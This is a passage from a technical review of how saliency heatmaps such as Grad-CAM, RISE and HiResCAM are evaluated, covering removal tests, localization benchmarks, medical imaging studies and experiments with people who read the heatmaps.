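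### Patch occlusion and average drop

Before these scores existed, Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against patch occlusion by comparing how each ranked the parts of an image. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the average rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other methods, but its correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps is weak. CAM requires a rebuilt network, so its correlation probably describes a different classifier. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference because it misses redundant evidence. For example, covering one wheel of a car may barely change the score if another wheel is visible.

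Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced with Grad-CAM++, needs only one extra run per image. One rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and measures how much probability is lost:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; P_i - O_i)}{P_i}$$

$P_i$ is the class probability for the whole image $i$, and $O_i$ is the probability after the image is multiplied by its heatmap. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for another, the drops are 25% and 0%, since a rise counts as a drop of 0%, and the average drop is 12.5%. Another measure, increase in confidence, is the share of images for which the probability rises.

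Average drop favours broad heatmaps, whether or not they are accurate. Lower scores are meant to be better, and a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect 0% because it leaves the image unchanged. *SVD-Fusion CAM* omits both measures because *Opti-CAM* had reported a flaw in them.

### How the fill changes the ranking

Images with thousands of blank pixels are unlike anything in the training data. *SVD-Fusion CAM* describes this as a greater problem for brain scans than for ordinary photographs, because diagnosis depends partly on fine texture.

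*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows how much can depend on the fill. Its main dataset contains wafer maps, small images in which each pixel shows whether a chip on a silicon wafer passed its test. The classifiers had to recognise the pattern of failed chips, such as a ring or a scratch. The paper used Grad-CAM for three of its four networks, including Swin-Tiny, a transformer whose grid shrinks from stage to stage as in a convolutional network. For the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, it used attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information from the patches to the class token.

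The table gives the deletion scores on 198 wafer maps per network.

| Network and heatmap | Heatmap, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Heatmap, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

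With zero fill, attention rollout on ViT-Tiny was far ahead of the three Grad-CAM combinations. When the same heatmaps were tested with blurred fill, ResNet-18 came first and ViT-Tiny third. Zero is the background value of a wafer map, so zero fill erases a failed chip completely, whereas blurring a tight cluster of failed chips leaves a smudge. This makes zero fill the more sensible choice for wafers, but ordinary photographs have no equally natural blank value.

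Compared with the random column, Grad-CAM did little better than chance on ResNet-18 and slightly worse than chance on DenseNet-121. Without that comparison, the scores of 0.486 and 0.544 might suggest that Grad-CAM works better on ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer.

The paper attributes this to how indirectly Grad-CAM measures a network's decision. A coarse grid may also contribute. Swin-Tiny's last grid had only 2 by 2 cells, and standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink a 64-pixel image just as far. But Grad-CAM also scored no better than chance on ViT-Tiny (0.492), whose patches form a 16-by-16 grid, so coarseness can't be the only cause.

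### When the test resembles the method

When the wafer audit applied the same method, RISE, to all four networks, deletion scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.130, compared with 0.221 to 0.544 before. The paper concludes that the earlier large gap came from the explanation methods, not the networks. This is reasonable, since RISE found pixels that mattered in all four.

It is less clear how far RISE's own lead reflects better heatmaps, because RISE, much like the deletion test, sets pixels to zero and records the class probability. If a network reacts to a blank patch in a certain place for reasons unrelated to the pattern, RISE counts the reaction as importance, and its deletion score improves as a result. Repeating the RISE test with blurred fill would have helped to separate this effect from any real improvement in the heatmaps, but the paper used that fill only for Grad-CAM and attention rollout.

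Despite the resemblance, RISE can score worse than Grad-CAM. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs, with networks trained to tell defective products from good ones. On 200 photographs of defective products, RISE had worse (higher) deletion scores than Grad-CAM for ResNet-18 (0.886 against 0.413), DenseNet-121 (0.938 against 0.671) and Swin-Tiny (0.709 against 0.509). Masks with finer grids didn't solve the problem.

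The paper suggests that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet may be responsible. The scores point to another possible explanation. On DenseNet-121, RISE's pixel order scored 0.938 when the test removed pixels and 0.937 when it restored them to an all-zero image, so the probability of "defective" must have stayed high through most of both tests. The network may well classify a product with blank holes as defective. In that case, nearly all of RISE's masked images would get the same high probability, and the heatmap would be mostly sampling noise.

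### Retraining and less visible fills

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a new network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. ROAR computes heatmaps for all training and test images and replaces the hottest pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with a constant. If the new network's accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the hottest pixels were informative. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, most of them based on gradients, did no better than random removal. Only certain methods that average over several noisy copies of the image did better.

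ROAR takes a lot of computation, because it trains a new network for every method and every fraction of pixels. It also tests something slightly different from faithfulness. Suppose the original classifier recognises trains only by their chimneys, although the rails would work equally well. A faithful heatmap highlights the chimneys. When ROAR removes the chimneys and trains a new network, that network learns to use the rails, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap scores poorly.

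The shape of the removed region can reveal the class as well. If the heatmaps closely follow the outline of each object, removing the hottest pixels leaves a train-shaped hole in one picture and a bird-shaped hole in another. A network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the holes, so its accuracy falls less the more precisely the heatmaps trace the objects.

Rong and colleagues found in 2022 that this leak strongly affected the results of removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), doesn't retrain the network. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. The rankings of the methods were then more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first, and the test needed only a small fraction of ROAR's computation.

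Filling from neighbouring pixels has the same weakness as blurring did on the wafers. If part of a defect remains around the hole, the fill can partly restore the defect, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted it appears to have missed it. A large hole becomes a smooth patch, which may also be unlike the training images. ROAD reduces the influence of the fill but can't remove it, since every test of this kind has to put something in the hole.

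### Comparisons from 2026

*SVD-Fusion CAM* compared two versions of its method with eight others on 180 brain scans and 180 PASCAL VOC photographs. The single-layer version uses only the last convolutional layer, and the multi-scale version also uses an earlier layer with a finer grid.

| Method | Deletion, scans | Insertion, scans | Deletion, photographs | Insertion, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
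| SVD-Fusion CAM, multi-scale | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, single layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.461 | 0.823 | 0.358 | 0.837 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.515 | 0.766 | 0.372 | 0.821 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.505 | 0.793 | 0.399 | 0.793 |
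| XGrad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.674 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.706 | 0.573 | 0.640 |

HiResCAM had the best score in three of the four columns. Its heatmaps differ from Grad-CAM's even though the EfficientNet classifiers end in global average pooling, because the feature maps were taken before the last activation function, where the gradients still vary from cell to cell. The same choice puts XGrad-CAM at a disadvantage, because its formula divides by the sum of the activations, which can be close to zero when some are negative. The paper therefore doesn't treat XGrad-CAM's low scores as evidence against the method in ordinary ReLU networks.

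The gaps among the leading methods are small. The multi-scale version's lead over HiResCAM on insertion for brain scans was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The clearest finding is that Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, did poorly on both datasets. Removal tests can apparently identify a method that has little to do with the classification, even if they can't reliably rank the better ones.

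The multi-scale version did worse than most methods on deletion for brain scans. The paper attributes this to the test, arguing that a finely structured heatmap removes scattered pixels, which dam 	ages the image less than removing one large region. It also argues that deletion is least trustworthy on medical images. Both points may be right, but they also excuse the poor result of the paper's own method. The paper didn't test removing pixels in random order, which would have provided a check because it also removes scattered pixels.

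In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations become more faithful as a network becomes more accurate. They examined 90 networks, saved at ten stages of each of nine training runs. The runs covered VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. The networks' accuracy ranged from about 10% to 80%.

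For Grad-CAM, Göller and colleagues measured the correlation between the importance of features and the change in the prediction after removing them. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three designs. They still conclude that the more complex designs generally gave more faithful explanations, particularly as their accuracy increased, but they base this on CRAFT, which explains a prediction through recurring visual concepts instead of a single heatmap. CRAFT's scores rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, both when they removed important concepts and when they also retrained the network. These results are therefore no reason to trust a Grad-CAM heatmap more because the network is accurate. Stages of the same training run also resemble each other, so the 90 networks provide far fewer independent cases.

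*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on lung cancer CT scans with four convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The evaluation combined localization, removal tests and heatmap consistency. Grad-CAM highlighted tumour regions for most of the convolutional networks but was much less faithful for the transformer. Panboonyuen attributes the transformer's result to attention linking distant parts of the image. That result agrees with the wafer audit, where Grad-CAM on a vision transformer did no better than a random order. Panboonyuen also warns that the heatmaps may not always match the evidence the networks used.

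### Why a random order is needed

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs. Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.925 and Grad-CAM++ had 0.932, both well above the 0.7267 that RISE achieved on ImageNet. But restoring the pixels in random order scored 0.902, so the heatmaps improved on chance by only 0.023 and 0.030, or about 23% and 31% of the distance between the random score and a perfect 1.

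The blurred starting image probably explains the high random score. In a separate test of damaged photographs, the network's accuracy stayed above 90% up to the fourth of five levels of blur. If the network can still classify a blurred leaf, the insertion test starts with a high probability, and restoring the pixels in any order will score well.

On the deletion test, where lower scores are better, the heatmaps scored 0.340 and 0.356, worse than the 0.225 for a random order. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and signs of disease are spread across it, so the network can still use the rest after one compact region is removed.

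The four-cell example shows the same pattern if either wheel alone is enough and a heatmap ranks wheel a first but wheel b last. Its insertion score is 0.80, the best possible, because the first restored cell is already sufficient. Its deletion score is also 0.80, which is worse than the 0.67 of a random order, because wheel b stays visible until the end. A heatmap can thus get a perfect insertion score while missing half of the evidence. Mandal and colleagues consider insertion and average drop more informative than deletion for their leaves. Those two metrics do show that the highlighted region is enough to support the answer, but the deletion result suggests the network may use much more of the leaf than the heatmap highlights.

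Random deletion may also have lowered the probability by making the photograph noisy rather than by removing the right pixels. It covers the photograph with speckles, and this network classifies speckled images poorly, with accuracy falling to 20% under the strongest added noise. The two tests must also have used different fills. With the same fill, the random order would have scored about the same on both, as it did on the wafers (0.498 and 0.492 for ResNet-18), but here it scored 0.902 and 0.225.

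A fairer control would remove regions of the same size and smoothness as the heatmap's but in the wrong place, for example by using another photograph's heatmap. If removing pixels with the correct heatmap lowers the probability faster, neither speckles nor the shape of the removed regions can easily explain the difference.

Mandal and colleagues also found a lower average drop for Grad-CAM (41.5%) than for Grad-CAM++ (61.6%) and concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to this network. But they described Grad-CAM's heatmaps as broader, and a broader heatmap hides less of the leaf. Comparing the two methods with the same total amount of the image visible would show whether any of the difference remains.

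Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used deletion and insertion on a task that should suit these tests better. The evidence for a hand sign is mostly in one small region, so removing that region leaves the network with little other evidence. Ahmed and Syfullah report that the tests, together with a check using random weights, confirm that the network's predictions depend on the signing hand.

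### Reading a score

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels when ranked by heatmap value. Doubling every value, squaring positive values or adding a constant leaves both scores unchanged. A good score is therefore not evidence that, for example, the chimney mattered twice as much as the wheels.

A good average score over many images doesn't guarantee that any single heatmap is good. Over 594 wafer maps, ResNet-18's deletion scores had a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.270, so some heatmaps did far better than others. Someone who has to rely on one heatmap can run the test on that image alone, with a control and a second fill for the removed pixels.

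If the heatmap scores better than the control with both fills, removing or restoring the pixels it ranks first does affect this classifier's output. This is useful evidence for an engineer who suspects that a classifier recognises trains by their rails. A poor deletion score with a good insertion score suggests that the rails are enough for the classifier to recognise the train, but that it can also do so without them. Neither score shows whether the classifier relied on the rails in the complete photograph, where the locomotive was also visible.

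## Comparisons with regions marked by people

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a box or outline that a person drew around the object, whereas removal tests compare it with the classifier's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues used a localization test to judge CAM in 2015, and their results started a line of research using heatmaps to find objects rather than to explain classifiers. Many researchers also use localization tests to judge explanations, but this only works under certain conditions.

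### From heatmap to box

A heatmap fades gradually, so researchers have to turn it into a box before comparing it with an annotator's box. Zhou and colleagues keep every pixel above 20% of the heatmap's maximum, find the largest connected region and draw the smallest box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues do the same for Grad-CAM with a threshold of 15%.

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box around a dog measures 100 by 100 pixels. A predicted box that covers exactly its top 60 rows has an IoU of 0.6 and passes. A 50 by 50 pixel box that covers only the head has an IoU of 0.25 and fails, although it lies entirely on the dog.

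On ImageNet, the predicted class must also be correct. The top-1 localization error is the share of images for which either the classifier's top class or the box for it is wrong. The top-5 error is the share for which none of the classifier's top five classes is both correct and paired with a correct box.

The pointing game is more lenient. It counts a hit if the hottest pixel of the heatmap lies inside a region that people have marked as the class. Accuracy is the fraction of heatmaps that score a hit, averaged over the classes. The pointing game needs no threshold, and a heatmap that highlights only the dog's head still counts as a hit.

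### Early results

The table shows the results of Zhou and colleagues on the ImageNet test set, along with those of networks trained on hand-drawn boxes.

| Method | Trained on boxes | Top-5 localization error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| CAM on the rebuilt GoogLeNet, hand-tuned box selection | No | 37.1% |
| CAM on the rebuilt GoogLeNet | No | 42.9% |
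| Pixel gradients | No | 46.4% |

CAM came within three percentage points of AlexNet without training on any boxes. But it used a newer network, and GoogLeNet trained on boxes was still more than ten points ahead. The 37.1% figure also depends on a special rule for choosing boxes. Zhou and colleagues took a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and one loose box for the third. They kept this rule because it helped on the validation images, so hand-drawn boxes influenced the result, though not the training.

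Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on an unaltered VGG-16 with CAM on a rebuilt one. Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 localization error (56.51% against 57.20%) but a higher top-5 error (46.41% against 45.14%). Grad-CAM's main advantage was that it didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, while rebuilding the network for CAM raised the top-1 classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

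That difference in accuracy, rather than better boxes, also explains Grad-CAM's small lead on top-1 error. Grad-CAM's unaltered network named the right class for 69.62% of images and got both class and box right for 43.49%, so the box was also right in 62% of the cases where the class was right. For CAM, the figure is 64%.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE in the pointing game with methods that use a network's internal values. One of these, c-MWP, traces a class score back through the network and subtracts the evidence for other classes. The images came from PASCAL VOC and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

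| Network and images | RISE | CAM | c-MWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, VOC | 87.33% | not applicable | 80.00% |
| VGG-16, COCO | 50.71% | not applicable | 49.60% |
| ResNet-50, VOC | 88.94% | 90.60% | 89.20% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 55.58% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

RISE was well ahead on VOC with VGG-16 and slightly behind the other two methods with ResNet-50. This is a good result for a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The comparison did not include a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, so it is hard to say how much of a score near 90% comes from photographers centring their subjects.

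The ordinary pointing game also tests a method only on classes that are present in the image, so a method that highlights something for every class is not penalized. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made heatmaps for a network's top five classes, some of them absent from the image, and let the method reject a class if the heatmap's maximum was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% in this version and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

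The Grad-CAM paper also compared its heatmaps with records of where people looked to answer questions about images. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but above the zero expected of random heatmaps. The network may have used different evidence from the people, or the heatmaps may not have accurately shown the evidence it used.

### Finding objects from image labels alone

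Naming the objects in a photograph takes much less work than drawing boxes around them, and outlining them pixel by pixel takes the most. If a classifier trained only on names can produce a usable heatmap, nobody needs to draw the boxes. Researchers call this approach weakly supervised localization, or weakly supervised segmentation if the goal is to label every pixel.

When heatmaps are used for segmentation, their hottest pixels usually serve as provisional labels, called seeds, for training a separate segmentation network. Selvaraju and colleagues used seeds from Grad-CAM heatmaps to train SEC, a segmentation method by Kolesnikov and Lampert.

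The main obstacle is that classifiers often need only a small, distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, while the box or outline covers all of it. *CAM Back Again* (2024) lists many kinds of remedy, including altered training images, new training methods, finer heatmaps and separate networks for classification and localization. Hide-and-Seek removes random patches from the training images so the network has to learn other parts of the object. ACoL adds a second output branch and erases from its input whatever the first branch relies on most. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly.

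These methods seemed to improve steadily between 2016 and 2019, as the reported top-1 localization accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

### Progress under equal tuning

Choe and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that most of this progress was an illusion. One cause was the fixed threshold. Suppose an object fills the middle four cells of a strip of six, and two methods give these heatmaps:

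| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Method B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 20%, method A selects one cell and fails with an IoU of 0.25, while method B selects exactly the right four. But both methods rank the cells in the same order, and with a threshold of 5% method A would also be perfect. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the heat in much the same way as method B. Choe and colleagues therefore score each method at whichever threshold suits it best:

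$$\text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_\tau \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ \mathrm{IoU}\left( \mathrm{box}(s^{(n)}, \tau), B^{(n)} \right) \geq 0.5 \right]$$

Here $s^{(n)}$ is the heatmap for image $n$, $B^{(n)}$ is the annotated box, and $\tau$ is the threshold, which is the same for all $N$ images.

The other cause was tuning. Newer methods have more settings, such as how much of the image to erase, and researchers had chosen them using annotated images, sometimes from the test set. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated images, five or ten per class, and the same 30 random trials to find good settings. They repeated this for three networks and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages), which took about 9,000 GPU hours.

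The table gives the averages over all networks and datasets. The last column uses a later measure that averages over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as reported in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. For OpenImages, which has outlines instead of boxes, both columns use average precision over pixels.

| Method | Average at IoU 0.5 | Average over three IoU levels |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 61.2 |
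| Hide-and-Seek | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| CutMix | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| ADL | 63.7 | 59.9 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 59.2 |
| SPG | 62.7 | 59.6 |
| Network trained on the annotated images | 75.7 | – |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 52.3 | – |

The best later method beat CAM by 0.2 points on the first measure, and none beat it on the second. A blob in the centre, which ignores the image, scored 52.3, so CAM's use of the image added 11.5 points. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the study, again found no significant improvement since CAM. It also found that Hide-and-Seek and ACoL improved networks' classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points, so part of the reported gain in top-1 localization may have come from naming more objects correctly, as with Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

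Choe and colleagues got the best score, 75.7, from the simplest use of the annotated images, which was to train a network directly on the few that the other methods had used for tuning. Its advantage over CAM was largest on the birds (92.0 against 68.8), where all the classes look broadly alike, so one annotated image for each of 200 species provides 200 examples of a bird. The advantage was small on ImageNet (66.3 against 63.5), and the network needed eight to ten annotated images per class to overtake CAM.

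Tuning also can't always separate an object from its background. In the earlier duck example, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that, even if we know exactly how strongly each patch predicts the label, a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background. They suggest changing the data, for example by adding pictures of water without ducks.

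Research on the task has since turned to large pretrained models. In an August 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues describe methods that combine CAM with CLIP, with image features from DINO (a network trained without labels), or with outlines from SAM (a general segmentation model). *CAM Back Again* instead returned to plain CAM with modern convolutional networks. SAM's outlines can help find an object's edges, but a heatmap shaped by a second model explains the classifier less well. Eshghi and colleagues list this mixing of sources as an open problem.

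### Radiologists' outlines

Developers often show doctors heatmaps alongside a classifier's diagnosis, so it matters whether the heatmaps highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and patch occlusion. The classifiers had learned to detect ten findings from labels alone. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew a second set. Comparing the two sets shows how closely experts agree.

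Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localized best, but it was clearly worse than the second group of radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). Its hottest pixel fell on the finding 29.4% less often than the single point the radiologists chose (15.0% to 43.2%). These figures include only X-rays on which the classifier had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses don't explain the gap. A threshold tuned for overlap gave similar results, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain it either.

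Results differed widely between findings, which the averages don't show. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. The preprint also reports a larger gap for findings that occur several times in one image, but the abstract of the published version (2022) mentions only size and shape.

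Support devices such as tubes and pacemakers are the most puzzling case. The classifier recognised them with an AUC of 0.969, so it ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random one without 96.9% of the time. Yet the average overlap was only 0.163, and the hottest pixel lay on a device only 35.7% of the time. A coarse heatmap can easily miss a thin tube by a few pixels, but the classifier could also have used other signs that a patient is seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the classifier or the explanation method causes such failures.

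In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun and colleagues tested whether heatmaps from eight methods located abnormalities, changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights, and were consistent across separately trained networks. They used one dataset with outlines and one for detection. Every method failed at least one test, and all eight performed worse than networks trained to locate the abnormality. Five methods failed the random-weights test on the dataset with outlines, and two failed it on the detection dataset. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network to find abnormalities, which agrees with Choe and colleagues' findings for photographs.

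*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better results, with an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images and a pointing accuracy of 91%. The few lesions that the heatmaps missed were mostly faint or smaller than 3 mm. Localization evidently depends heavily on the task and the network, so a score from one medical application is weak evidence about another.

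### Larger networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks, which usually classify better, also rely more on the right regions. They used 11 networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families, with 7 million to 303 million parameters. They applied five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM but not RISE, to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

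Their main measure selects the hottest pixels in the heatmap, equal in number to the pixels in the annotated region, and reports the fraction that lie inside that region. If a finding covers 700 pixels and 140 of the 700 hottest pixels fall within it, the score is 0.2.

Cedro and Chlebus made 90 statistical comparisons between network sizes, using this measure and a second one. They found no significant difference in 48, the largest network was best in 11, and a smaller network did as well or better in 31. Most of the differences were slight. Pretraining on ImageNet helped Grad-CAM on the pet images, where ResNet-50's score rose from 0.373 to 0.458, but it had no consistent benefit across the study.

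The scores look worse still when compared with chance. Randomly chosen pixels would on average score the fraction of the image that the marked region covers. That fraction is 0.18 for COVID-19, where Grad-CAM scored between 0.195 and 0.349; 0.30 for pets, where it scored between 0.313 and 0.458; and 0.014 for pneumothorax, where it scored between 0.009 and 0.024. Many of these heatmaps were barely better than random, so the study mostly compares networks whose heatmaps all localize poorly.

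The pneumothorax networks had AUCs of up to 0.87, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have used cues outside the annotated regions. That is plausible, but the regions are also tiny, covering 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of a 7-by-7 grid. Full-resolution methods didn't do much better (at most 0.033), so the coarse grid can't be the only reason for the low scores, though the heatmaps from these methods tend to be noisy. The transformer results need extra caution because the study applied Grad-CAM after the last attention step, where the patches can no longer influence the class token.

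### Why overlap doesn't measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should judge an explanation's correctness by its overlap with an object, because an accurate heatmap scores low whenever the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as recognizing a train by its tracks. The proper reference would be the regions that the classifier used, but people can't draw those without already understanding the classifier well enough not to need an explanation.

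Their experiment on PASCAL VOC supports this. They used the same altered networks as before, for which HiResCAM divides the class score exactly and Grad-CAM does not. They compared both heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM was slightly better at finding objects, even though its account of the score is less accurate. Its average overlap was 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet-121 variant, where HiResCAM was better for nine of the 20 classes.

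Draelos and Carin then showed crowd workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps side by side for 250 image-class pairs from the ResNet-34 variant, without naming the methods. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, for 3,750 answers from 42 workers. They judged Grad-CAM's heatmap larger more often than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder for all 20, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's heatmap more focused on the object in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. For potted plants, however, they judged HiResCAM's heatmap larger in 68% of answers.

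Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients gives more weight to feature maps that cover much of the object. The heat then spreads beyond the cells that raised the class score, which often increases its overlap with the annotated region because annotators outline whole objects. People who pick the heatmap that looks best would also tend to favor heatmaps that wrongly highlight these extra cells.

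### When overlap is informative

Overlap depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, so a low score is easier to interpret if one of the two is already known to be sound. Draelos and Carin accept overlap as a test of the classifier when the heatmap is provably faithful. They infer from HiResCAM's low overlap that their networks relied partly on the background and other objects.

IoU alone is not enough to support that inference, because a heatmap that covers 30% of a dog and nothing else has the same IoU, 0.3, as one that covers the entire dog and more than twice its area in background. The share of the heat that falls inside the outline would distinguish the two cases.

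Overlap can test the explanation method if the classifier is known to use the object. Petsiuk and colleagues, who regard localization as only a proxy, agree that a good explanation should score well in the pointing game when a classifier relies on objects. Researchers can ensure that it does by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label, for example by pasting each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds in both the training and test images. If the classifier is still accurate, it must be using the object, and a heatmap that highlights the background is wrong. Rao and colleagues achieved something similar with their separated grids, where only one quarter of the image could affect the score.

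The pointing game suits such a test better than IoU, because the classifier may rely only on a dog's head, and a faithful heatmap shouldn't score lower for leaving out the legs. The objects should also appear away from the centre of the image, because the central blob that Choe and colleagues used as a baseline located 52.5% of the objects on ImageNet, even though it doesn't depend on the image or the classifier.

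## Experiments with people who read heatmaps

A heatmap can do well on a removal test or overlap with an object and still not help the person reading it. To test whether heatmaps help, researchers give people heatmaps and a task, and usually compare them with a group that does the task without heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of these experiments, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heatmaps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These figures overlap because one experiment can find a benefit for some images and none for others. Müller concludes that the task matters a great deal but the choice of heatmap method makes surprisingly little difference.

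The larger experiments described below didn't include RISE, although two of them tested other methods that hide parts of the image.

### Four tasks and their comparison groups

In the simplest task, people name the class that a heatmap explains. This tests whether heatmaps for different classes look different, so it makes sense to compare the results with those from another explanation method or from guessing. A faithful heatmap can fail this test. For example, if a classifier recognises trains by their rails, someone who sees only the rails may not answer "train".

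In a second task, people pick the better of two classifiers. Both classifiers must give the same answer for each image, because otherwise people can simply choose the one that is right more often.

Asking people to predict the classifier's output tests whether they have learned how it works. The comparison group has to see the same images and outputs without heatmaps, since people can learn a lot from the images and outputs alone. A careful experiment adds a group whose heatmaps come from a program that ignores the classifier and highlights whatever stands out in the picture. If that group improves too, the classifier's heatmaps may have helped only by making people look more closely.

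When the task is to catch the classifier's errors, the comparison group without heatmaps also needs to see the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the measured effect of the heatmap includes the benefit of seeing the answer. It is also useful to compare the results with the classifier's accuracy, because a person working with a classifier can do worse than the classifier alone.

Müller found that heatmaps helped people judge the classifier mainly when it was wrong, but helped them classify images themselves only when it was right. In the second task, a highlight can draw the eye to healthy tissue as easily as to a tumour.

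### Clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Methods that mark important regions, such as Grad-CAM, often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile", and they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

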